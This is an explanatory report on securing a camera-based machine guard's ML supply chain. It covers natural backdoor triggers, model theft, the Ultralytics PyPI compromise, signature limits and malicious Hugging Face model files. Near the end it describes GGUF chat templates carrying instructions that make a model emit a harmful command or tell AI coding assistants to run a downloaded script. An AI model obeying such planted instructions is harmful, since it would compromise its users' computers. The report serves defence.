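A trigger works on almost any picture, whereas an adversarial example normally works on only one. In the earlier cases, attackers had planted the trigger. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for triggers in 54 models that nobody had tampered with, 40 for images and 14 for text. The search found 315 triggers, with at least one in every model, and the paper calls them inherent backdoors. In a VGG16 classifier from PyTorch's official site, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture made the network give the attacker's label to 93.82 per cent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6 per cent of the picture.

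The researchers counted a trigger only if it altered the picture no more than the planted trigger of the same type. This limit allows large changes for some types. One type replaces half the picture with part of another object, and it succeeded 99.95 per cent of the time on average in 20 classifiers of small pictures, which did not surprise the researchers. The small patches are more worrying. They succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time in all 20 classifiers.

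Tao and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the composition of the training data. They found triggers that worked on three networks of different designs, then tried them on five others trained on the same pictures. Most still worked more than 70 per cent of the time. They suspect that networks trained on the same collection learn the same superficial cues, such as a colour that happens to go with one class. In one experiment, they trained three networks on different random selections of 80 per cent of the data. The triggers from all three were mostly blue, and each worked on the other networks between 80.9 and 96.3 per cent of the time.

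That experiment is weaker than it looks, because two random selections of 80 per cent share most of their pictures. It shows that similar data produce similar weaknesses, but the researchers only suggest that more varied data might remove them. The network's design also affected whether triggers transferred. A trigger found on a transformer (the type of network in newer CLIP and DINO encoders) also worked on a ResNet-50 in 72.4 per cent of cases, while triggers found on the ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer.

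Natural triggers help explain the false alarms in the TrojAI programme. *SecurityNet* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports results from running a trigger-search tool called Neural Cleanse on public classifiers presumed clean. The tool flagged 20.9 per cent of those trained on one set of small pictures and 13.7 per cent of those trained on house numbers. The examples inspected in the study were not usable triggers, because the patches covered most of the object. One patch traced the outline of a bird and produced the label "bird". A flagged model may therefore contain nothing an attacker could use.

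These results don't show how exposed the guard is, because Tao and colleagues studied classifiers and the guard is a detector with a new final layer. But the guard's backbone was trained on ImageNet, as were half of the 40 image models in the study, and an attacker needs only the public weights and a few hundred pictures to look for a trigger.

### Stealing a model, or finding out what it learned from

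*SecurityNet* is a collection of 910 public image classifiers trained on 42 datasets. Zhang and colleagues built it because most attack research used small networks that the researchers had trained themselves, often badly. They tested two privacy attacks, and both worked less well on good public models than earlier papers had suggested.

Model theft means building a copy of a private model by giving it images, recording its scores and training another network to reproduce them. Copies of ImageNet classifiers averaged 36.3 per cent accuracy, against 73.1 per cent for the originals, even when the attacker had half of the original training images. The copy of a network with about 145 million weights reached 25.6 per cent. Models for simple tasks were much easier to steal. For house numbers, a task with ten classes, the copies kept 95 per cent of the original accuracy. Using a larger network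 for the copy made the results worse.

Sharing a public base seems to make a model easier to steal. Zhang and colleagues had little success copying classifiers of bird species, and they attribute an earlier team's better results to the fact that both the target and the copy started from models pretrained on ImageNet. The press guard's simple task and public base both favour a thief. But it reveals no scores, and nobody can show it thousands of pictures without standing in front of it. Stealing the weights file from a workstation, a backup or a scrapped unit is more realistic.

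The other attack, membership inference, estimates whether a particular picture was in the training set. A network tends to give higher confidence scores to pictures it was trained on, especially if it has memorised them instead of learning a general rule. Zhang and colleagues deliberately assumed a strong attacker, who had the model's full scores and some known training pictures. The attack's AUC was about 0.565 for two easy datasets and generally below 0.6 for ImageNet, little better than guessing. It was above 0.8 for almost all the bird classifiers, which had 200 similar classes and only a few thousand training pictures.

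A model fine-tuned at a protected site resembles the bird classifiers more than the ImageNet ones, because its owner has only a small set of similar pictures. *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (2020) treats fine-tuned models as a separate target because the private pictures are the ones the owner added. Membership inference can only test whether a picture the attacker already holds was in the training set, and cannot extract pictures from the weights. But that might be enough to confirm that a leaked photograph came from a certain plant, or that a stolen model belongs to a site with a certain layout of machines. An operator whose photographs are confidential should therefore control the fine-tuned weights as strictly as the photographs, including when a contractor or supplier asks for a copy to diagnose a fault.

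### Whether secrecy helps

The case for hiding the choice of base model is reasonable. The near-blank pictures worked only on the encoder they were made for, and Wang and colleagues' attack needed the right weights. An attacker who has to guess among a ResNet, CLIP and DINOv3 does more work and fails more often.

Hiding a model has not stopped attackers, though. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes attacks on classifiers trained on commercial services from Amazon and Google, carried out without access to their internals. After 800 queries, the attackers' pictures fooled the Amazon model 96.19 per cent of the time and the Google model 88.94 per cent. *The Cost of Learning from the Best*, a conference talk, described using open-source object detectors to attack hidden ones, and called the comfort of keeping models in the cloud a "(false) sense of security". Tao and colleagues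 believe that natural triggers come mainly from the data. If so, hiding the architecture also does little against them, because nearly everyone trains on ImageNet or COCO.

The press guard is harder to probe than a cloud service, because 70 test pictures would mean 70 walks past the camera, and someone would notice. Which backbone it uses is more likely to leak through a manual, a tender document, a former employee or a second-hand unit. If the builder sells the guard to other factories, an attacker can buy one. The secret has to last as long as the equipment, which may be 15 years. A plant can change a leaked password in a minute, but replacing the backbone requires new training, new testing and an outage.

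Keeping the base model secret also limits outside review. Tao and colleagues could find the natural triggers, and Zhang and colleagues could measure the false alarms, because the models were public. If the model is secret, the plant's own inspector cannot look up what others have found, and a customer will not know that their machine is affected when a publisher withdraws the backbone.

The builder can avoid much of this problem by giving the base model's name and hash to the customer, the regulator and the testers, while keeping the fine-tuned weights, detection scores and site photographs in-house. The builder need not advertise the base model on a website, but should assume that the attacker knows which one it is when calculating how safe the press is.

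### From a picture file to a factory floor

The alterations that Wang, Pulfer, Tao and their colleagues made exist only in image files, as most planted triggers do, so they are of little use to someone in front of a camera. A person who can change the guard's video could use them, but could just as well replay an old recording of an empty floor.

Distance, angle and lighting offer no protection when a system accepts image files from outsiders. Suppose a plant uses a public encoder to check weld X-ray files supplied by the welding contractor. The contractor has a motive to get a bad weld accepted and complete control over the pixels. The plant would be wise to take the X-rays itself or have an inspector compare a sample with the originals.

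At the press, the attacker's first obstacle is the size of the patch. Tao and colleagues' small patch was roughly 22 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. If the guard's camera covers 6 metres of floor, a patch filling the same share of the image's width would be 59 centimetres wide, about twice the length of a hard hat. A detector evaluates regions of the image separately, so a smaller patch close to the person might still work, but nobody can assume it would.

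The patch also has to work in nearly every picture as the wearer approaches. With the camera 4 metres up, a hat at 1.75 metres is 2.25 metres below the lens. If the wearer crouches so that the hat is at 1 metre, the distance is 3 metres and the patch appears three quarters as wide. The patch turns with the wearer's head and passes through shadow. The main benefit of having the public detector is that an attacker can allow for such changes by testing many variations on it.

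The attacker must enter the plant or persuade someone to wear or carry the object, which limits who can try. The person wearing or carrying it is the one in danger. For sabotage, false alarms may be more attractive, because an object that the detector mistakes for a person can repeatedly stop the press from a corner of the marked area without putting anyone at risk.

### Defences that change the model

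Adversarial training teaches a network to resist adversarial examples by adding them to the training set with their correct labels. Tao and colleagues tested five ResNet-50 models trained this way. Against mild adversarial training, small patches still succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. Against the strongest version, patches had to exceed the size limit to work, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 75.80 to 56.13 per cent. Retraining a network on patches found in that network worked better. In one test, it cut patch success from 94.99 to 26.93 per cent and lowered accuracy by about two points, but the half-picture trigger still worked every time.

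Wang and colleagues retrained their face model to keep its features away from those of the public base. Attacks then produced the attacker's chosen answer 30.87 per cent of the time, down from 92.6 per cent, and the team's own method could no longer recognise the base model. But attacks still produced some wrong answer 91.45 per cent of the time, and for a guard that distinguishes only people from background, any wrong answer about a person is a miss. Accuracy on ordinary faces also fell from 98.55 to 95.69 per cent, roughly tripling the errors. A plant that accepts the same loss of accuracy in a press guard may injure more people by accident than it saves from attack.

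Another possible defense is to fine-tune models from different public bases and take the majority answer. Wang and colleagues proposed this but did not test it, and they noted that other researchers had fooled a group of models by attacking all its members together. The near-blank pictures suggest that different encoders fail in different ways, though natural triggers suggest that encoders trained on the same pictures may fail in the same way.

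### Defences outside the model

A sensor that doesn't use images avoids the shared weakness. A light curtain, for example, is a row of infrared beams, and the press stops when anything breaks one. If the curtain alone misses one entry in a thousand, an attacker who blinds the camera completely can raise the miss rate only to that figure, and knowing ResNet-50 doesn't help them raise it further. Adding a second camera with a different model, instead of the curtain, would not guarantee such a limit.

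An independent interlock goes further by making the dangerous state physically impossible. A switch on a gate can cut the motor's power whenever the gate is open, regardless of the camera's output. This also protects against planted backdoors and ordinary faults. Both the wiring and the logic have to be independent. The switch should therefore act directly on the motor supply, and the vision computer should be able to stop the press but never restart it or override the switch.

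Plants often buy a camera guard because a gate slows the work. An operator who feeds the press by hand every few seconds will resent opening a gate each time and may tape its switch down. A curtain set far enough from the press, with the camera as an additional stop, is a better compromise than a gate that operators have disabled.

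## The compromised Ultralytics YOLO packages, and what signatures prove

A light curtain limits the harm a fooled camera can do at the press, but it doesn't protect the computers on which the builder trains and tests the guard. Those computers run other people's code, which can read files, change weights and open network connections. The guard's detector relies on PyTorch, but many builders use Ultralytics, a library that trains and runs the YOLO family of object detectors with a few lines of code. In December 2024 an attacker put malware into four Ultralytics releases.

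The package had about 60 million downloads by then, according to the software security company ReversingLabs. The newsletter Open Source Watch reports more than 260,000 in one 24-hour period. Automated systems make many of these downloads, so the figures measure exposure rather than the number of victims.

### A branch name that ran as a command

Python programmers install most libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public server. Ultralytics kept its source code on GitHub and used GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, to package the code and upload it to PyPI. Each automated procedure, called a workflow, runs on a temporary computer that GitHub provides. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* counts 11 workflows with tens of runs an hour, and suggests that this activity helped the attacker's changes go unnoticed.

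One workflow formatted code that outsiders proposed. It had access to the project's passwords and keys, and it inserted the name of the outsider's branch (a named line of development) directly into a command. The attacker gave a branch a name that contained another command, and GitHub's computer ran that command. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had reported the same type of flaw to Ultralytics on 14 August 2024. The company fixed it that day and reintroduced it ten days later, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

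On the evening of 4 December, an account named openimbot submitted two proposals with such branch names. The attacker later deleted the script that the commands fetched, but GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* reproduces a recovered copy. The script searched the temporary computer's memory for the token that controls the project's build cache, a store of downloaded files that workflows reuse. According to the reconstruction in *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* (Woodruff, 2025), the attacker also took a credential for the project's bot account and an old key for uploading to PyPI.

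The formatting workflow and the release workflow shared a cache. The attacker put altered files into it, and the release workflow restored them. Those files added malware to the package during the build, while the source code on GitHub stayed clean.

### Four bad releases

| Release | Uploaded (UTC) | Time online | Route to PyPI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 12 h 24 min | Ultralytics' release workflow | Mined cryptocurrency |
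| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 1 h | Ultralytics' release workflow | Mined cryptocurrency |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 8 h 27 min | Direct upload with the old key | Sent environment variables and a file list to the attacker |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 h 42 min | Direct upload with the old key | Mined cryptocurrency on Linux |

The bot account started the release of 8.3.41. Woodruff presumes that the attacker controlled the account and had removed a check that let only Glenn Jocher, the company's founder, start a release. The malware was XMRig, an ordinary program for mining the cryptocurrency Monero. It ran in the background, starting when a user's program created a YOLO model.

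Mining uses a lot of processor time, so people soon noticed. Less than three hours after the release, a user of Google Colab, an online programming service, reported that Google had blocked their account for mining. Early the next morning, according to TechTarget, a developer called metrizable reported that the PyPI package differed from the code on GitHub. Another user saw their processor at 100 per cent. PyPI stopped offering the release at 09:15.

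Jocher started the 8.3.42 release that afternoon as a safe replacement. The maintainers had not yet found the source of the malicious code, so the workflow added it again, and people who updated to get rid of the miner reinstalled it. Version 8.3.43, released later that day, and version 8.3.44 were clean.

The attacker returned on 7 December and bypassed the workflow by uploading with an old permanent key. Ultralytics had adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named workflow that presents a short-lived token, but it had not cancelled the key, even after the first intrusion. Khan announced at 04:00 that the two new releases were malicious, but they stayed online for another six hours.

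Version 8.3.45 ran its malicious code as soon as a program loaded the library. It sent the attacker the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues could read the stolen data because the attacker had used a free web service that kept the first 100 requests. In *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (2024), they report that the first request from a Linux machine arrived at 01:42:36, 51 seconds after the release, and that the service reached its limit 43 seconds later. Each run sent two requests, so the 100 requests came from 50 runs, 44 of them on GitHub Actions. Most of the early victims were therefore other projects' build systems, which had fetched the newest version automatically.

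### What a builder could have seen

OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that the malware was in the files on PyPI but not in the repository. A builder could therefore not have found it on 4 December by reading all of Ultralytics' public code, but could have found it by opening the package and comparing it with the source, as metrizable did.

Comparing a published package with its source code works well for Ultralytics, because most of the package is readable Python. PyTorch's packages contain compiled machine code, so a builder would have to compile the same source with the same tools, and even then the files might not match. The comparison also requires finding the source. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found that in four registries, including PyPI, between 14.7 and 42.4 per cent of packages lacked a valid link to a source repository,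 depending on the registry.

Suppose the metalworks had built its guard on YOLO and installed 8.3.41 that evening. Many small industrial computers have ARM processors, and the miner's code, which Schulz and colleagues reproduce, did not run on ARM Linux machines. The code also had to download the miner from the internet, so it would have failed on an isolated network. But on an ordinary PC with internet access, the miner would have competed with the detector for processor time and could have slowed the guard dangerously.

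An attacker who wanted to hurt people could have done much worse with the same access, because the library handles nearly every step between the photographs and the finished detector. Malicious code inside it could replace the downloaded starting weights with backdoored ones, or paste a sticker onto some of the 120 training photographs and delete the box around the person wearing it. It could also change the program that calculates the test score, so that a bad model appeared to pass. None of these changes needs a network connection or would keep the processor busy afterwards.

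Uninstalling the library would not repair a model trained with it. The builder would have to discard the weights and train again on a clean machine, using photographs whose hashes still matched. The Ultralytics attacker did not tamper with models or photographs. Woodruff says "we got very lucky" with an attack that was fairly harmless and easy to notice.

### What signatures and attestations record

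To make a digital signature, the publisher's software computes a file's hash and combines it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. This is more secure than posting a hash next to a download, because an intruder who replaces the file can also replace the hash but cannot make a valid signature without the private key.

Publishers can lose permanent signing keys or have them stolen, so Sigstore, the system PyPI uses, avoids them. The signer proves an existing identity, such as a particular GitHub workflow, and receives a short-lived certificate. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. According to *Sentry* (2025), the verification software consults this log.

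An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was made. On PyPI, it links the package's hash to a source repository, a workflow and a commit (one exact version of the code). PyPI had introduced attestations only weeks before the attack, and Ultralytics was already producing them.

| Check | 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the file match the hash PyPI holds? | Yes | Yes |
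| Does it have a valid attestation? | Yes | No |
| Is there matching activity in the public repository? | Yes | No |
| Is the package free of malware? | No | No |

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* explains how the records helped. The attestations and Sigstore's log showed that 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had come through the genuine workflow, and not from someone uploading with a stolen key. The malicious code therefore had to be in the source repository or to have entered during the build, and investigators then traced it to the cache. For the 7 December releases, the missing attestations and the lack of activity on GitHub pointed to the old key. PyPI also found that the attacker had not exploited any flaw in PyPI itself. (A later account, *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026), says that a stored key uploaded the first two releases too, but PyPI's records contradict this.)

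Jocher's advisory said the attack "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff, whose employer helped build the attestation system, objected that the attack had not bypassed anything. He pointed out that the workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had correctly verified them (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*).

Woodruff was right, and this limits what attestations can prove. The attestation for 8.3.41 was accurate about which workflow built the file and from which commit. But the workflow had also used poisoned files from its cache, which the attestation did not list and users downloading the package could not inspect. Signing comes last in a build, so a signature covers whatever the earlier steps produced, including malware. An attestation from a compromised build system may even make a bad package look more trustworthy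 than an unsigned good one.

### Refusing a release without evidence

An installer that required an attestation would have rejected versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. In 2024, PyPI hoped that tools would start doing this. In November 2025, pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, added an optional setting that rejects any release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured how well the setting works. It blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded JavaScript packages, 14 of them because of a single legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The setting can recognise an attack only if the package had stronger evidence before, and only 17.5 per cent of the attacked packages in a census of malware reports did. In a smaller set of reconstructed attacks, it flagged 17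 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them through by adding evidence with the access they already had.

Waiting before installing new releases did better. Of the 41 malicious releases Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, a rule against installing anything less than a day old would have excluded 36. It would also have excluded all four Ultralytics releases, since none stayed online for more than 12 and a half hours. A metalworks that updates its software once a year loses almost nothing by waiting a month. But the rule depends on other people installing first and noticing the problem, so it offers little protection against malware that acts only when a sticker appears in a detector's input.

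The builder should also record the exact version and full hash of every package, so that a later installation cannot silently fetch a newer version. If the builder checks attestations, they should compare the repository and the workflow but not the complete signing identity, which usually includes a branch or release label that changes for harmless reasons. Santos-Grueiro found that comparing the complete identity raised an alert for 75.8 per cent of packages with at least two such signatures.

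Adoption figures vary with the packages counted. Gooding reports that about 5 per cent of PyPI's 360 most-downloaded packages had attestations when the feature appeared, and 9 per cent a few weeks later. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* found them on 2.0 to 6.6 per cent of packages in each of the four registries it studied in 2026. Santos-Grueiro found them on 40 per cent of sampled PyPI packages, but sampled only packages that release regularly, which are more likely to have automated builds. Few users look at the evidence. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install* (2026), AI programming tools retrieved it in 2.1 per cent of 192 trials on packages that had attestations.

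Attacks like the one on Ultralytics have continued. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* lists ten compromises of GitHub workflows and publishing credentials up to May 2026. Six ended with malicious packages on PyPI, five of them between March and May 2026. In one of the six, the attacker published a malicious version of the lightning package with an old permanent key, which trusted publishing would have stopped. In another, which hit mistralai and guardrails-ai, the attacker poisoned a cache, as at Ultralytics, and then stole the short-lived token from the memory of the genuine workflow, so trusted publishing did not prevent the attack. Only about 22 per cent of some 56,000 repositories that publish through the standard GitHub tool had switched to trusted publishing.

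### Signing a model

Model files can be signed too. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). It handles models of any format and size, and it accepts Sigstore identities, certificates or ordinary key pairs. A specification, OpenSSF Model Signing, followed in June. The chip company NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them.

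The press guard's builder currently has only the eight digits in the file's name to check. If PyTorch's developers signed the file, the builder could check all of it and confirm who had signed it, even after copying it from a colleague or an internal server.

**A valid signature shows that a file is unchanged since signing, not that its training data or weights were clean.** Jin and colleagues could have signed the backbone whose backdoor became active after fine-tuning, and the signature would have passed every check. The same is true of a model that an honest laboratory trained on LAION images from a domain that had changed owners. A signature protects against tampering after signing. If the signer's identity is genuine, it can also give investigators a name to start with when a model turns out to be bad. Automatic signing at upload offers less, since the site would also sign a file that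 had already been tampered with.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current methods have no efficient way to tie signed records of training data to the resulting model. Existing prototypes do part of this and would help with new models, but they cannot produce evidence about an ImageNet training run that finished years ago. Even a complete record would show only which images were used in training, and someone would still have to check whether any were poisoned.

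A signature can also cover too little. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only the weights, not the configuration files or surrounding code. In the press guard, the minimum score for reporting a person might be stored in an unsigned configuration file. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 would make the guard miss people, even though the weights would still pass the signature check. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the system starts would prevent this, but publishers on open model hubs rarely sign the whole bundle.

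The signature also stops matching as soon as the builder changes the model. Fine-tuning, exporting to ONNX and rounding the weights to 8 bits each produce a new file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) deals with this problem in language models, where the publisher signs the original model but users often run a compressed copy. The builder can solve part of the problem by signing an attestation at each step that records the hashes of the input and output files, the script and the software versions. The guard should then check the final signature each time it starts, and keep the press stopped if the check fails.

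### A bill of materials for the press guard

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. CycloneDX and SPDX are two common formats. CycloneDX treats a model as a component and attaches a model card, a structured description of the model's training, performance and limits. SPDX describes models and datasets as separate items linked by relationships such as "trained on". Either format could hold the following information for the guard.

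| Information | Downloaded detector | Finished guard |
|---|---|---|
| Name and supplier | fasterrcnn_resnet50_fpn, PyTorch's developers | Press guard model, the builder |
| Hash | Full SHA-256, which the builder computes | Full SHA-256 of the rounded ONNX file |
| Parent model | A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, exact file unknown | The downloaded detector, by hash |
| Training data | "ImageNet" and "COCO", by name | 120 photographs and their labels, each with a hash |
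| Training method | Published command and notes | Script, settings and package versions |
| Test results | Published score on COCO | The builder's own tests at the press |
| Limits | Nothing about guarding machines | Lighting, clothing and camera heights tested |
| Evidence of training | No signed record of the run | The builder's attestation for each step |

A builder who kept records while working can complete the right-hand column in a day. Only the original developers could fill the gaps in the left-hand column, and even they may no longer be able to. An accurate bill of materials marks these entries as unknown, even where the dataset's name is known.

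Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, show how common such gaps are. They took the 97,940 models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, that had more than 100 downloads, and ran a tool from the security non-profit OWASP that turns each model's public page into a CycloneDX file. Every file was valid. The share with each kind of information varied greatly:

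| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Name, type and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |
| Information about training | 0% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The zeros probably understate the true figures. Many model pages do describe an intended use, so a field that is empty in all 97,940 files suggests that the tool failed to extract the text. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that extraction may affect their results. The low figure for datasets is harder to dismiss, since the tool evidently could read that field when a publisher had filled it in.

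The tool also gives each file a score out of 100, and the average was 54.31. This overstates how much the files describe, because 20 of the points come from formal fields, such as a serial number, that the tool fills in automatically. Descriptions of the model's training, limits and risks are worth at most 30 points, and the average model scored about 6. A plant that accepts a supplier's completeness score without reading the file could approve a model while knowing little more than its name.

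Image classifiers are more likely than other models to have their datasets documented. Of the 1,082 in the study, 84 per cent have at least one dataset listed, presumably because many publishers trained on ImageNet and said so. Only 4 per cent have a safety risk assessment.

Even an incomplete software list would have helped on 5 December 2024, because a plant could have searched it for Ultralytics 8.3.41 instead of asking every engineer. An automatic search based on OSV's entry would have raised some false alarms, because the entry also lists the clean versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44. The plant's list has to include the software on the training computer. A guard that runs an exported ONNX file does not need Ultralytics, so a list of the software on the device beside the press would not have included the library that trained its model.

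## Hugging Face: model files that run code, and the break-in of July 2026

The record of software on the training computer should also cover the model files opened there, because opening one can run code. Builders who want a newer backbone than ResNet-50, such as CLIP or DINOv2, often get it from Hugging Face. The site keeps each model in a repository, a version-tracked folder containing the weights, a settings file, a description and sometimes Python code. Anyone with an account can create a repository.

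### Why opening a file can run a program

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch has long used it for weights. A pickle file contains short instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object, such as "make a list" or "put these values in it". One type of instruction makes Python fetch a function by name and call it. PyTorch needs this to rebuild its blocks of weights, but the instruction can call almost any function installed on the computer, including one that runs system commands. Someone who writes a pickle file by hand can therefore make it start a program while the weights load, and the model may still work perfectly afterward.

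The weights file for the press guard is in this format. If the builder opened a malicious version on the workstation, it could copy the site photographs, change their labels or steal passwords. The malicious code would probably not reach the computer beside the press directly, because the builder exports the finished network to ONNX, which stores the weights and a description of the calculations without Python instructions. But an attacker who controls the training computer can change the network before the export.

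Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loading function has by default blocked calls to any function outside a short approved list. Some older scripts turn this protection off because their files will not load with it. Before version 2.6, a flaw let certain files run code even when the user had turned the protection on.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove this problem. A safetensors file begins with a short header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the weights. The loading program copies the weights into memory and does not run any code from the file.

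The safetensors format only protects the computer from code hidden in the weights file. A backbone with a planted backdoor can still be saved as a valid safetensors file, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers. The format also doesn't identify who made the file or protect against other files in the repository. If a repository offers only pickle weights, some loading programs will use them unless the user forbids it. A builder who needs such a model can open it once on a spare machine with no network connection and no stored passwords, save the weights as safetensors, record the new file's hash, and wipe the machine.

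### Code beside the weights

Some networks need calculations that the standard libraries lack, so their developers put Python files in the repository. Hugging Face's libraries are meant to run these files only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. In July 2026 the security company Zafran described three flaws that let a repository bypass this option in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators. The metalworks might use such a generator to make extra training pictures showing, for example, people crouching in protective clothing beside the press.

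Diffusers downloaded a model in two steps. It checked for custom code in the settings file, which arrived first, then fetched the rest and loaded it. The Hacker News reports that any trick that gave the loader code the check had not seen would get past the option. In one simple case, when the user asked for no custom code, the library turned Python's `None` value into a file name and looked for None.py. If the repository contained a file of that name, the library ran it.

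Another flaw let an attacker add code after the check by changing the settings between the two steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives the gap as about 0.3 seconds, and only a first download was vulnerable. An attacker could still exploit such a short gap on a popular repository. If people downloaded a model for the first time 100,000 times a day, or 1.16 times a second, an average of 0.35 of them would be in the gap at any moment, so a single brief change would catch somebody about three times in ten. The attacker could then restore the old settings and try again later.

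The remaining flaw had several variants, one of which worked on a model already saved to the user's disk. Hugging Face fixed all of them in version 0.38.0 on 1 May, about six weeks after Zafran's first report, by moving the check to the point where the library loads code. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers and said that Hugging Face's security team had acknowledged it. Transformers matters more to most vision developers because it loads CLIP and DINOv2.

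These flaws complicate the advice to freeze package versions. A metalworks that froze its version of diffusers in April to guard against a bad release like Ultralytics 8.3.41 would have kept the flaw as well. It has to check its frozen versions against public vulnerability lists and decide when an update is worth a new round of testing.

### What the scanners search for

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows the results on the model's page. One of its tools, Picklescan, lists the functions that a pickle file would call and compares them with a blocklist of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs reports that researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, found functions that run code but were missing from the blocklist. A blocklist is never complete because Python has many functions and every added package brings more. PyTorch's approved list is easier to maintain because rebuilding weights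 takes only a few functions.

ReversingLabs also found malicious pickle files that were broken partway through. Python runs a pickle file's instructions in order, so it ran the harmful ones before reaching the broken part, but Picklescan could not scan the files properly. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the files opened a connection that let an attacker send commands to the user's computer.

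In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, the analyst halaali198 describes a similar gap. The file used an older PyTorch container, which PyTorch still opened but the scanners did not account for. Every result on the page read either "No issue" or "Queued". This is one individual's report, but it agrees with ReversingLabs' finding that a scanner can miss what the loading program does if it reads the file differently from that program. A builder should also treat "Queued" as no result.

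None of these tools looks for backdoors in the weights, so a vision model with a green mark on its page may still have a backdoor that lets a sticker hide a person from it.

### Five models or 51,700

Published counts of bad models on Hugging Face differ by a factor of thousands. For the most recent count, the security site malspark checked all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. It found five malicious models, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the next day, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

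All five models were in GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers. A GGUF file can include a chat template, a small script that arranges the user's message in the form the model needs. Two of the models had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. Their templates contained instructions for the model to begin each answer with a command. A user who pasted that command into a terminal would start the hidden program, which could steal passwords and control the computer. The other three models had templates with instructions for AI coding assistants to download and run a script. Loading any of the five models did not by itself trigger the attack.

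| Who counted | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, 2024 | Models on the hub | Submissions that performed hidden actions when loaded | About 100 |
| Protect AI, by May 2026 | Over 4 million models | Issues rated unsafe or suspicious | About 352,000, in 51,700 models |
| malspark, November 2026 | 572,184 chat templates | Malicious GGUF models | 5 |

The counts by the security companies JFrog and Protect AI come from *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024) and The Next Web (2026).

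Much of the difference arises because the two groups counted different things. Protect AI's larger figure is the number of issues, and each flagged model had nearly seven on average. Its 51,700 flagged models, about 1.3 per cent of those examined, include some with files rated only suspicious. A scanner can flag a pickle file that calls an unusual function for a good reason, just as a backdoor detector can flag a natural weakness in a clean network. JFrog used a narrower test, looking for models that did something hidden, and most of the 100 it found appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

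malspark looked at intent as well, and in only one place. Its five models are about one in 114,000 of the templates it read. The scan did not cover pickle files, so it can't show that the problem has shrunk since 2024 or that Protect AI's figure is inflated. A hub also removes models after complaints, so a count on a single day misses earlier attacks. And a scan can count only the tricks its makers thought of. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners had raised no alert on malspark's five.

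Download figures are also an unreliable count of victims. The account behind the two models with hidden programs did not change their templates until 26 November, so earlier copies contain the program but lack the command that starts it. Those two models had 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Automated systems may have made some of the others.

Because of the late change, a model can also pass a proper inspection and become dangerous days later. Pillar Security had warned Hugging Face about malicious chat templates in June 2025. According to TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face did not class them as a direct vulnerability and left users to vet their models.

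### What carries over to vision

Most of the documented cases involve language models. An ordinary vision network has no chat template, so the trick in malspark's five models would not work directly on the press guard. But if an engineer at the metalworks runs a free coding assistant on the training computer and lets it execute commands, a malicious template in the assistant's model file could lead to changes in the guard's photographs, scripts or weights.

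The pickle danger applies fully to vision models, because PyTorch saves them in the same way as language models. Custom code and loader flaws are risks for vision models too. So is the program hidden at the end of a model file, since it does not depend on what the weights are for, although something else has to start it. The builder can remove the program by loading the weights on an isolated machine and saving them to a new file.

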